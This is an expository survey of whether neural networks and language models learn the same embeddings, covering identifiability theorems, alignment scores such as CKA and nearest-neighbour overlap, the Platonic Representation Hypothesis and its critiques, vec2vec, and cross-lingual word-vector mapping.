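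Multiplying the embeddings by an invertible matrix doesn't change the network's outputs if the readout compensates for it. Roeder and colleagues proved the converse, that no other change to the embeddings preserves the outputs. So properties that every invertible matrix preserves, such as one vector lying halfway between two others, are the same in all networks with these outputs, while angles and distances may differ.

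If the hidden states are also varied enough, the same argument applies to the differences between readout vectors. This matters for the embedding of "red" in models with weight tying, where a word's input row is also its readout row. In other models, the theorem doesn't apply to the input row.

Even if all ideal networks agree in this sense, they may not be accurate. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability, where every ideal run reaches the same representation up to a simple transformation, from structural identifiability, where the representation matches the hidden factors that produced the data. Structural identifiability requires an extra assumption about how those factors produce the data. Roeder and colleagues warn against confusing the two. A network can learn a social bias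 that is "fixed" for a given dataset and task, and the agreement between runs can give that bias "a false veneer of certified objectivity".

### Linear properties that all equivalent models share

Researchers often find simple linear patterns in language models. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" in the readout is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Since different vectors can produce the same predictions, such a pattern might be missing from another network that makes the same predictions. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) asked in *All or None* which patterns must appear in every model with the same next-word probabilities.

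Marconato and colleagues first removed two assumptions from the theorem: that the readouts are varied enough and that both networks use vectors with the same number of dimensions. Without these assumptions, the linear map connects only the parts of the vectors that affect the dot products. In the toy network without grass, this part has one dimension. A network with a single number per word, red = 2, orange = 1, blue = −3, fire = 1 and sky = 0, gives exactly the same probabilities as the version with two numbers per word. Marconato and colleagues call the number of dimensions in this part the effective complexity of the model, and they prove that all models with the same probabilities share it. Adding grass to the toy network raises its effective complexity to two.

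Parallel steps turn out to have an exact counterpart in the predictions. Within the part of the space that affects the outputs, the two steps are parallel if and only if

log( p(easy|s) / p(easiest|s) ) = β × log( p(lucky|s) / p(luckiest|s) )

for every text s, with the same nonzero number β each time. Equivalent models have the same probabilities, so either all of them have this kind of parallelism or none does.

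Marconato and colleagues prove a similar result for questions about a text. For example, the text "All roads lead to Rome" might be followed by the question "What is the written language?". In some models, the part of the hidden state that determines the choice between the possible answers is the same linear function of the hidden state before the question for every text. If this holds in one model, it holds in every equivalent one, provided that the directions involved all affect the outputs. The same goes for linear probing, in which a linear classifier predicts the answer from the hidden state before the question.

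The predictions therefore fix these patterns, regardless of the training run. The patterns aren't necessarily facts about meaning, though, because the definitions apply to any strings. Marconato and colleagues point out that the step between two random strings like "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te" could be parallel to the step between two others. When parallel steps connect related words, the reason is probably a regularity in how people write.

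The theory also predicts less order than researchers find. It allows arbitrary distortions in the parts of the vectors that don't affect the outputs. Large distortions would hide parallel steps in the usual plots, which show the directions with the most variation, but the steps are visible there. Marconato and colleagues suggest that designers may choose vector lengths at which every dimension matters, or that the architecture and training algorithm may favour tidy solutions among the equivalent ones. If the second explanation is right, some of the order comes from how networks learn, and a different algorithm could have produced less.

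### When outputs are only nearly equal

Two real networks never have exactly the same outputs, so the theorem is only useful if networks with nearly equal outputs also have nearly matching vectors. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that two networks can have nearly equal outputs without having nearly matching vectors. The paper measures the difference between outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two networks' probabilities for each word, weighted by the first network's probabilities. Ordinary language-model training reduces the KL divergence between the text and the model.

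Two networks can make nearly the same predictions but have very different vectors, because of unlikely words. Suppose that after red, one network gives sky a probability of one in a million and grass one in a billion, and another network swaps these two probabilities. Both give fire nearly all the rest. The KL divergence is about 0.000007, and the difference would hardly ever show in a text. But the vectors depend on logarithms of probability ratios, and these differ greatly between the networks. With the readouts for fire, sky and grass as before, red is at (20.7, 6.9) in the first network and at (13.8, −6.9) in the second. If this swap occurs after some words and not after others, a linear map will generally not undo it.

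Nielsen and colleagues prove that the divergence between two networks' predictions can be arbitrarily small while their hidden states remain far from any linear match. They start with readout vectors of equal length in different directions, and place each hidden state closest to the readout of its most probable word. To build the other network, they shuffle the readouts among the words and move the hidden states along with their top words. Lengthening the readouts makes both networks more certain of the same top word, so differences among the remaining words contribute less and less to the divergence. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. They measured the alignment between the two networks' representations of the same inputs by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map connects the two sets of vectors exactly. This alignment score stayed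 at 0.001 or lower.

They built these networks by hand, which shows that the mismatch is possible but not that training produces it. Their example from training is weaker. They trained image classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, using only two numbers to represent each image in the final hidden state. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the alignment score was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their predictions were not close. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs and more similar hidden states.

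A different measure of the outputs gives a guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) compare two models' logits, the scores before softmax, after subtracting their average for each input. They prove that if the average difference in these scores is small enough, the models' final hidden states must be close to a linear match. For red in the example with fire, sky and grass, the distance between the two sets of scores is 9.8, even though the KL divergence is almost zero.

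A small KL divergence also limits the score distance if every word has a probability of at least τ, but the limit is too loose to help. The limit on the squared distance is 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 possible next words, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. Training on text therefore fixes a hidden state firmly in directions that separate likely next words, and much more loosely in directions that only affect unlikely ones.

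### Earlier layers

The linear theorem applies only to the hidden state just before the readout. Earlier layers feed into nonlinear layers, which can undo changes that no matrix could undo. For example, a network could store the cube of each number in an early layer and take cube roots in the next. This would move orange from (2, 1) to (8, 1), red from (2, 0) to (8, 0) and blue from (−1, 2) to (−1, 8), and no single matrix produces all three changes. The input rows are even less constrained. As long as every word has a different row, sufficiently flexible later layers could in principle compute the same outputs from any table.

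Real layers have limited flexibility, and training may make some tables more likely than others, but the outputs alone don't determine those limits. In 2025 Nielsen and colleagues still described results for intermediate layers as an open problem. Roeder and colleagues had compared four sizes of the language model GPT-2 and found a closer linear match in the last layer than in three earlier ones, as one would expect if the guarantee applies only to the last layer.

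Nelson and colleagues have since proved a result for earlier layers. Suppose two networks have the same outputs, and the layers above the hidden states stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Then the hidden states match up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most c√(2L + L²)Δ, where c and Δ don't depend on the network. With no distortion (L = 0), the match is exact. This is more than the linear theorem gives for the last layer, since rotations, reflections and shifts preserve distances.

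The limit on the error grows quickly with the distortion, however. A distortion of 1% makes the square root 0.14, and a factor of two makes it 1.73. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, although they cite evidence that several common training techniques push networks towards it. So the result gives a reason why earlier layers might agree, but it doesn't establish that they do in any particular language model.

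Stronger assumptions can narrow the remaining freedom. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) show in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* that a linear ambiguity shrinks to reordering and rescaling under certain conditions, including that only some concepts change between two texts.

### Can one of two equivalent networks be better?

When two networks have exactly the same outputs and their readouts are varied enough, linear probing at the last layer can't justify preferring one network's internal organisation to the other's. Any classifier that works on one network's hidden states also works on the other's once the matrix A is folded into its weights. Any reason to prefer one network has to come from earlier layers, from properties that A can change, or from outputs that are only nearly equal.

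Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They studied small networks that draw a picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked from random variations. For each of these networks, the researchers trained another by gradient descent to draw the same finished picture. They could then display what each internal unit computes as a small picture.

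One of the pictures is a skull. In the Picbreeder network, the units build up a symmetrical face in an orderly way, and changing a single weight can open or close the mouth. The network trained by gradient descent draws almost the same skull, but its units show irregular patches, and changing a single weight mostly warps the image. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation, in contrast to a unified factored representation. It is fractured because the network computes separately what it could compute once, such as the two halves of a symmetrical face, and entangled because one weight affects features that should be independent. They hypothesise that large models may also have fractured entangled representations, and that this may harm their ability to generalise, create new things and keep learning.

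The linear theorem doesn't rule out such a difference, because these networks output colours instead of probabilities over a vocabulary, and the comparison concerns units in the middle of the networks. The difference is also more than a choice of coordinates, since the nonlinear functions in the units give these networks a privileged basis.

Neither network is better, though, if we judge only by the finished picture. The case for the Picbreeder network is that small changes to it produce other plausible skulls, so it would be a better starting point for drawing more. A doubter can reply that this adds a task, that the two networks are not equivalent on the larger task, and that "better organised" therefore only means "more useful for what we want next". Defenders of the ranking would answer that symmetry is a property of the skull itself, so a network that computes it once has captured something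 about the skull that the other has not, whatever the next task is.

The comparison between the two training methods is also uneven. The network trained by gradient descent was trained on one picture, and nothing in that training favoured treating the mouth as a separate part. The Picbreeder network came from a long series of human choices among varied pictures, which may have favoured networks whose parts vary in ways people find meaningful. A language model learns from a vast range of texts, so the result for a single picture may not carry over to it. Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis, and their direct evidence comes from the small picture networks.

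Nielsen and colleagues (2026) made a comparison that relies less on visual judgment. They trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" on images with labelled attributes, one by minimising the KL divergence from the teacher's outputs and another by matching its scores. KL training can reproduce a teacher's predictions, but a linear classifier recovered the attributes very poorly from this student's hidden states. The student trained on scores preserved them much better, so someone who needs those attributes has a measurable reason to prefer its hidden states. But the people who labelled the images chose the attributes, and the teacher's own representation was the one to copy, so the result ranks the students by how faithful they are to that teacher.

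## Do separately trained networks reach the same embedding?

The theorems about linear maps describe ideal networks, so we have to measure how closely real networks agree when they are trained separately. Two early studies, by Wendlandt and colleagues (2018) and by Antoniak and Mimno (2018), found that a word's nearest neighbours change with the random seed and with the sample of training documents.

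Small differences between training runs can change which words count as neighbours. Suppose "red" has a cosine of 0.62 with "crimson" and 0.61 with "scarlet". A second run that shifts each cosine by 0.02 may swap the two. This should affect rare words more, because a network sees them in fewer sentences. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) found this pattern when comparing language models with text-embedding models on common English words. The neighbours of frequent words matched more closely between the two kinds of model, and the noise seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, so that a word four times as common would have half the noise.

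Two networks could have "the same embedding" in the sense that they have the same numbers, the same distances between inputs, or the same nearest neighbours. The same numbers guarantee the same distances, which guarantee the same neighbours, but not the other way round. "The same embedding" could also mean that some map translates one network's vectors into the other's. Even a perfect translation may not preserve nearest neighbours. In the toy network, diag(1, 3) translates perfectly between two versions in which orange has different nearest neighbours.

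### Two scores for agreement

One network may use 768 numbers per vector and another 4,096, so their vectors can't be compared directly. Researchers instead give both networks the same inputs and calculate an alignment score by comparing how the vectors relate to one another within each network.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which inputs are nearest to each other in each network. It is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest in the other, averaged over all inputs. The score is 1 if all the neighbours match, and it averages k/(n − 1) for unrelated networks, where n is the number of inputs.

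Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses all pairs of inputs. For the toy network and the version with the second number tripled, the calculation goes like this:

1. Subtract each network's average vector from all its vectors. The original vectors become red (1, −1), orange (1, 0) and blue (−2, 1). The tripled ones become (1, −3), (1, 0) and (−2, 3).
2. In each network, make a table of the dot products of all pairs, including each word with itself. The entry for red and blue is −3 in the original and −11 in the tripled version.
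3. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables and add up the products, which gives 162.
4. Add up the squares in each table, which gives 58 and 522. Divide 162 by the square root of 58 × 522, which is 174. The CKA is 0.93.

CKA is therefore the cosine between two tables of dot products. A rotation or a uniform rescaling of one network doesn't affect it.

| Network compared with the original | CKA | Nearest-neighbour score (k = 1, by cosine) |
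|---|---|---|
| Rotated by a quarter turn | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second number tripled | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Second number tripled, words paired at random (average) | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The tripled version has the same outputs as the original, so a score below 1 doesn't mean that two networks compute different things. In the last row, we pair the words at random, for example red in one network with blue in the other, and the average CKA is still 0.55. A CKA of 0.55 would therefore be no evidence of agreement here.

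### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even if they have different training objectives and learn from different data, or even different kinds of data, such as images and text. A photograph of a red apple and the words "a red apple" both come from the same underlying event, and a network that models either kind of data well enough would have to model the events behind it. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The hypothesis claims both that networks become more alike as they improve and that they are approaching a model of the world.

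To test the first claim, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs, using ten neighbours for each photograph. Networks that did well on more of the 19 image tasks agreed more with one another than weak networks did. But 17 of the networks were transformers and the other 61 were ResNets, an older design, and many of the ResNets were trained on special collections of realistic or synthetic images. Some of the agreement among the strong networks may therefore come from similar designs and data.

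Huh and colleagues compared vision networks with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to the vision networks and the captions to the language models. Each picture has its own caption, so they could check how well a picture's neighbours among the pictures matched its caption's neighbours among the captions. For each pair of models, they tried all combinations of layers and kept the best score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision networks.

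However, the scores only reached 0.16, which means the networks shared 1.6 out of ten neighbours on average. That is far above the 0.1 expected by chance, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference is noise or a sign of major differences between the networks. They also report that CKA, which they tried first, showed only a very weak trend, even among models trained on the same kind of data. They defend the neighbour score by arguing that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

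"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which could lead them to the same one when many would fit the data. If two versions of a network have the same outputs, adding tasks or making the network larger can't favour one over the other, but a preference for simplicity could, just as a penalty on squared weights determines the angles between words.

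Huh and colleagues also derive convergence for an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and one description. A learner works like word2vec, but with observations instead of words and only one vector per observation. In the best solution, the dot product of two observations' vectors equals their PMI plus a constant. Two pictures occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do, so the picture learner and the text learner have the same PMI table. Apart from the constant, their vectors would therefore have the same dot products and could differ only by a rotation or reflection, so every distance would be the same in both.

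Real pictures and texts don't match one to one. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and no photograph corresponds to "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues shortened detailed captions to different lengths and found that vision and language models agreed more when the captions were longer, as one would expect if missing information limits agreement. They also acknowledge that networks could be alike for social reasons, because researchers often try to build systems that imitate human thinking. Their direct evidence for the second claim, that networks approach a model of the world, is a small experiment with colours. Landau and Keren object that convergence alone doesn't show what the shared representation is about.

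### What unrelated networks score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. One cause is that when vectors are long and inputs are few, chance resemblances between unrelated networks don't average out. Their analysis implies that for pure noise with d numbers per vector and n inputs, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.43 for vectors of length 768 and 0.80 for vectors of length 4,096. The effect is smaller for real hidden states, which vary much more in some directions than in others. The expected neighbour score of unrelated networks, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on vector length.

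The other cause is the search for the best pair of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to try, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024. The best of 1,024 chance scores will usually be higher than the best of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairing between the two networks' vectors, so that the vector for one input is compared with the vector for another. They then repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. Doing this many times gives the scores to expect from unrelated networks, and they set a threshold c that these scores rarely exceed. A real score s becomes (s − c)/(1 − c), or 0 if it is below c. A CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.43 with a threshold of 0.30, and 0.20 with a threshold of 0.50.

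After this correction, CKA and other global scores largely stopped rising with model size. Vision and language models still showed significant agreement on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, which holds that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on how near they are.

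*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) replied that the correction itself can remove a real trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA is higher in layers whose hidden states vary in many directions. When the procedure takes the best score over all layers, those layers can set the threshold even if the best real score comes from a different layer. Suppose one layer has a CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.10, and another has a CKA of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.50. Corrected by itself, the first layer scores 0.56. But the correction for the maximum compares 0.60 with a threshold of at least 0.50, which gives 0.20 or less. If large models have more of these high-threshold layers than small ones, the corrected score can fall with model size even though agreement is rising.

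Shi and colleagues found that the correction reversed the trend with model size in the LLaMA-1 models, from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from the hidden states of single models, without comparing any two. When they chose the middle or final layer in advance, the trend in corrected CKA kept its original direction. They conclude only that global convergence is still an open question. They also note that Huh and colleagues' idealised learners agree on all distances, while the evidence for the hypothesis shows agreement only on neighbours, which is much weaker.

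The neighbour score depends on the size of the test set. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues) found that neighbour agreement collapses on larger test sets if k, the number of neighbours compared, stays the same, and concluded that networks share only coarse structure. Among a thousand photographs, a dog's ten nearest neighbours may be dogs of all kinds, but among a million they may be brown terriers on grass. Two networks can agree on the first list and disagree on the second. In tests with sentence encoders and the last layers of vision models, the score stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to the test set. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse at least partly to the comparison being finer when k is fixed and the test set grows. On either explanation, agreement is easier to find among broad groups than among closely similar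 items.

### Structure, distances and shared attributes

CKA differs from the neighbour score in two ways: it covers all pairs of inputs, and it uses numerical similarities. If CKA shows less convergence, either difference could be responsible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by comparing networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links, like the shortest road network between a set of towns. The tree covers all the inputs, but the score only counts which links two trees share. In the toy network, the tree consists of the links from red to orange and from orange to blue. Tripling the second number changes their lengths from 1 and 3.2 to 3 and 4.2, but leaves the tree the same.

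After correction for chance, both tree overlap and neighbour overlap generally rose with model capacity. You et al. then put the two networks' link lengths on a common scale and weighted each shared link by how closely its lengths matched, using exp(−|log r|/τ), where r is the ratio of the two lengths and τ is the tolerance. A link whose lengths differ by 10% keeps 91% of its weight when τ is 1, but less than 0.01% when τ is 0.01. As they lowered the tolerance, agreement weakened and rose less with capacity, for both neighbours and trees. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, including across the whole set, but much less on distances. Weak agreement at the strictest tolerance, 0.0001, is little evidence by itself, because probably any two separately trained networks would show it.

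Shi and colleagues argue that the trees add little information about global structure. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88% of the links shared between the vision and language models they studied. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The number of other shared links was above chance but did not clearly grow with model size.

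Bangachev and colleagues suggest why different networks might give a word the same neighbours but at different distances. In their account, every network represents a thing as a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes. All networks use the same list of attributes, but the directions, the weight of each attribute and the noise can differ. For example, "red" and "orange" might share the attributes "colour" and "warm", while "red" and "blue" share only "colour". Every good network would then put "red" nearer to "orange" than to "blue". But a network that gave "colour" a large weight would put all three close together, while one that gave "warm" a large weight would put "blue" much further from the other two.

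To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These sparse versions often agreed more between vision and language models than the original vectors did. Subtracting each model's average vector and scaling every vector to length 1 also increased agreement, which suggests that some differences between models are simple distortions. These results support shared attributes only indirectly, because a sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network, and greater agreement doesn't show that its directions are the attributes in the explanation.

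### Networks without training

Shuffling shows how much networks agree by chance, but not how much they agree because of their design. Comparing networks before training, while their weights are still random, can show this. Usama and Chang (2026) made this comparison in *Convergence Without Understanding*, using 14 language models and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was 0.864 between two untrained models and 0.612 between two trained ones. The neighbour score was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

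Long vectors could explain much of the CKA result, since pure noise would give a CKA of about 0.84 with 800 inputs and 4,096 numbers per vector. They can't explain the neighbour score, because unrelated networks would score about 0.006 with the five neighbours Usama and Chang used. So the untrained models do tend to place the same problems near each other. A likely reason is that random weights still mix the words of a text, so texts that share many words or have the same format get similar hidden states in any such network. Shuffling wouldn't reveal this, because it also removes the similarity that comes from giving the networks the same texts.

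So a high score between two language models is not, on its own, evidence that they have learned the same thing. Usama and Chang also conclude that learning drives models apart, and that the agreement left after training reflects shared design and shared statistics of language. The averages don't establish this for every part of a model. In the middle layers, the trained models had a CKA of 0.944, which is higher than the untrained average. It fell to 0.274 in later layers, after the point where a classifier could first predict from the hidden states whether the model would answer correctly. Training could also replace agreement about surface features with a smaller amount of agreement about meaning. Total agreement would then fall, and neither score distinguishes the two kinds of agreement. Agreement between vision and language models is also harder to explain in this way, since images and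 text have no words or format in common.

Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.000 for the input embedding layer, which they attribute to the models' different vocabularies. This may not be evidence against a shared embedding of "red", because they measured only the last token of each problem. If most of the prompts ended in the same token, there would be almost no variation to compare.

They also found that models agreed more on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most of them got right (0.830). The difference is small, and it was reversed in mathematics, where the scores were 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. But the result shows that models can agree closely even when most of them are wrong, so high agreement doesn't guarantee truth.

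Design also affected agreement in a study of networks that predict what will happen next in a simulated environment. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, gave the same kind of predictor different vision networks as input. Predictors with transformer-based vision networks generally became more alike during training, while the one with a ResNet remained different. Design may also affect comparisons between models and the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study by Lin and colleagues in which the apparent advantage of larger models in predicting brain activity shrank or even reversed after the researchers used untrained models to control for vector length.

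### Translating without a dictionary

Computing an alignment score requires knowing which vectors come from the same input. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method intended to work without this information. It learns to translate between the vectors of two text encoders, which are networks that turn a whole passage into a single vector. It receives a million vectors from each encoder, but the two sets come from different passages, so there are no matching pairs to learn from.

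Such a translation is possible only if the two sets of vectors have similar shapes that are irregular enough. In the toy network, the distances are 1 between red and orange, 3.2 between orange and blue, and 3.6 between red and blue. If another network contains three unlabelled points with the same distances, only one matching fits. If all three distances were equal, six matchings would fit, and we couldn't tell from the vectors which was right.

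In vec2vec, an input adapter for each encoder converts its vectors into a common space, a shared network processes them there, and an output adapter converts the result into the vectors of either encoder. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. A vector must also stay nearly the same after a round trip to the other encoder and back, and after passing through the common space and returning to its own encoder. A further penalty keeps the dot products between pairs of vectors consistent after translation. When Jha and colleagues removed either the round-trip requirement or the dot-product penalty for one pair of encoders, the translator no longer found the right matches.

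Jha and colleagues tested their method by translating the vectors of new passages and checking whether the nearest of 8,192 vectors from the target encoder belonged to the same passage. The table summarises their results for five text encoders. Three derive from an earlier model, BERT, and the other two from different models.

| Encoders and passages | Cosine with the correct vector | Correct vector is nearest |
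|---|---|---|
| Different earlier models, untranslated | −0.03 to 0.04 | about 0% |
| Different earlier models, translated | 0.74 to 0.87 | 82% to 100% |
| Both from BERT, untranslated | 0.38 to 0.68 | 99% to 100% |
| Both from BERT, translated | 0.78 to 0.92 | 99% to 100% |
| Different earlier models, medical records, translated | 0.66 to 0.85 | 1% to 60% |

The first row is evidence against networks converging on the same numbers. Encoders derived from different earlier models produce vectors for the same passage that are almost at right angles before translation. Encoders derived from BERT do have similar numbers, but presumably because they started as copies of the same trained network and were then trained further, so their similarity doesn't show that separately trained networks agree.

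The second row supports translatability. The translated vector is nearly always closer to the right target than to any other, but it usually doesn't match the target exactly, since a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Matches can be found without pairs only if the two encoders share much of their structure, but they needn't share exact distances. Jha and colleagues regard their results as compelling evidence for a strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, in which a shared structure exists and can be learned without pairs. Their version is narrower than the original because it covers only networks with the same objective and the same kind of data. All the vectors used for training came from English questions and Wikipedia passages.

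The translations got much worse when the data changed. On tweets, the correct vector was still nearest in most cases, but on medical records the rate ranged from 1% to 60%. Translation from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, to the other encoders found the right vector in 0% to 72% of cases, and translation into CLIP found it in at most 35%. Translation worked better with Qwen, a much larger encoder. Among 1,024 candidates, the right vector was nearest 92% of the time in one direction and 88% in the other.

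Training is also unreliable. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators from different seeds for a pair of unrelated encoders, and only 3 found the right match at least 80% of the time within the allotted training. For related encoders, 14 of 15 did. The main results come from the best of several runs, so they show that a good translation exists and that this method can sometimes find it. Accuracy also depends on the amount of data, rising from 1% with 10,000 vectors from one encoder to 81% with 50,000.

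vec2vec's translator is a deep network, which can bend a space as well as stretch and rotate it. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* therefore doesn't establish that the encoders differ only by a linear map, the relation that Roeder and colleagues proved for ideal language models at the last layer. A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations instead. Success with a linear map would be evidence of a closer match, because such a map preserves equal offsets and a deep network need not.

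## Do languages put the same meanings into words?

Jha and colleagues translated between two sets of vectors for English passages, so both encoders had the same words to represent, but different languages may not have matching words. A correct embedding of "red" has to capture the word's meaning, and if other languages divide up the colours differently, each language may have its own correct embedding. Anyone who believes in a single correct embedding would have to find something in the world that favours one division.

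### Mapping English onto Spanish

In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013), Mikolov, Le and Sutskever trained word vectors separately on English, Spanish and Czech texts. They got translations of the 5,000 most common words from Google Translate, then found the matrix W that came closest to turning each English word's vector x into its translation's vector z, by minimizing the sum of ‖Wx − z‖² over all the pairs. To translate a new word, they multiplied its vector by W and chose the word in the other language whose vector was nearest to the result.

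Suppose a Spanish network has rojo (red) at (0, 2) and azul (blue) at (−2, −1). Only one matrix takes the toy network's red to rojo and its blue to azul, and it is a quarter turn. It moves orange from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). If the Spanish network has naranja (orange) near that point, the two arrangements match, which fitting the matrix to red and blue did not guarantee.

With news texts of several billion words, the first guess from English to Spanish was right for 53% of test words, and one of the first five guesses was right for 75%. These scores are on the low side because Mikolov and colleagues counted synonyms as errors. Many other wrong guesses were close in meaning. From Spanish to English, for example, "imperio" (empire) came out as "dictatorship", and "millas" (miles) as "kilometers". For English to Vietnamese, the first guess was right only 10% of the time, which they attribute partly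 to the many synonyms in their Vietnamese vocabulary. They explain the overall success by arguing that languages share concepts grounded in the real world, such as a cat being smaller than a dog. Another possible explanation is that newspapers in different countries report much the same events in much the same style.

In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) learned W without a dictionary. They trained it against a discriminator, as vec2vec later did, and then refined it using the word pairs that matched best. They also kept W close to a rotation or reflection, which preserves cosines, so the two languages' embeddings had to match more closely than if W could be any matrix. The table gives the share of 1,500 test words for which the first guess, out of 200,000 candidates, was a correct translation.

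| From English to | With a dictionary of 5,000 words | Without a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| French | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| German | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| Russian | 51.7% | 44.0% |
| Chinese | 42.7% | 32.5% |
| Esperanto | 29.3% | 28.2% |

For the first three languages, the shape of the two sets of vectors was enough to find the translations. But all these vectors came from Wikipedia, whose editions cover many of the same topics. For Italian, accuracy with a dictionary was 63.7% using vectors from Wikipedia and 44.9% using vectors from other web text, and Conneau and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the texts. So some of the agreement between the sets of vectors comes from what people chose to write about.

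### Why some languages don't align

The same method failed almost completely for some other languages. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) reports that it translated fewer than one word in a thousand correctly from English to Estonian, Finnish and Greek. Using a larger Finnish corpus, of 1.7 billion words, still gave an accuracy of zero. Finnish and Estonian nouns have more than ten cases, and each form of a noun has its own vector, so one English word may correspond to a cluster of Finnish ones.

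Other results in the same paper count against taking this as evidence that distant languages organise meaning differently. When Søgaard and colleagues used words with identical spelling as a starting dictionary, accuracy rose to 31% for Estonian, 28% for Finnish and 43% for Greek. When they reran the search without a dictionary, using different random seeds, about one run in ten did roughly as well on these languages as on Turkish, where accuracy was 33%. So a usable match existed, but the search usually missed it. Accuracy for English and Spanish also fell from 82% to zero when the two sets of vectors came from different training algorithms. Changing the algorithm doesn't change what Spanish words mean, so a failure of this kind is weak evidence about meaning.

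Søgaard and colleagues also compared the languages without any search. They took ten random samples of common English nouns and linked each noun to its nearest neighbours, then did the same for the Spanish translations. The links were identical in only one sample. But this test is very strict, because neighbours also change between two training runs on the same language.

Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, argue that much of the mismatch between languages comes from too little text and too little training. As a control, they aligned English with English, using all of Wikipedia for one set of vectors and only part of it for the other, so every word should map to itself. They scored each alignment by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the correct translation, so a score of 1 means that the correct word always came first. The score reached 1 only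 when the smaller text had a million sentences (for common words) or five million (for rare ones), and most Wikipedias in less widely used languages are smaller than that.

They also gave Spanish the same disadvantages as other languages. Spanish normally aligned with English much better than Basque did (0.757 versus 0.466, a gap of 0.291). The changes below are cumulative.

| Training texts | Spanish | Basque | Gap |
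|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Same topics as well | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| Word endings removed as well | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

The gap between Spanish and Basque shrinks by more than half, but equalizing the amount of text accounts for little of this. Most of the change comes from removing word endings, which makes Spanish align worse and barely affects Basque. The result is therefore weaker evidence for poor training than the smaller gap suggests. The Quechua result is more striking, since Spanish aligned about as badly as Quechua when both had only 409,000 words of text. But all of these scores were below 0.1. They show that a shortage of text can ruin an alignment, but we can't tell from them how well Quechua would align with more text.

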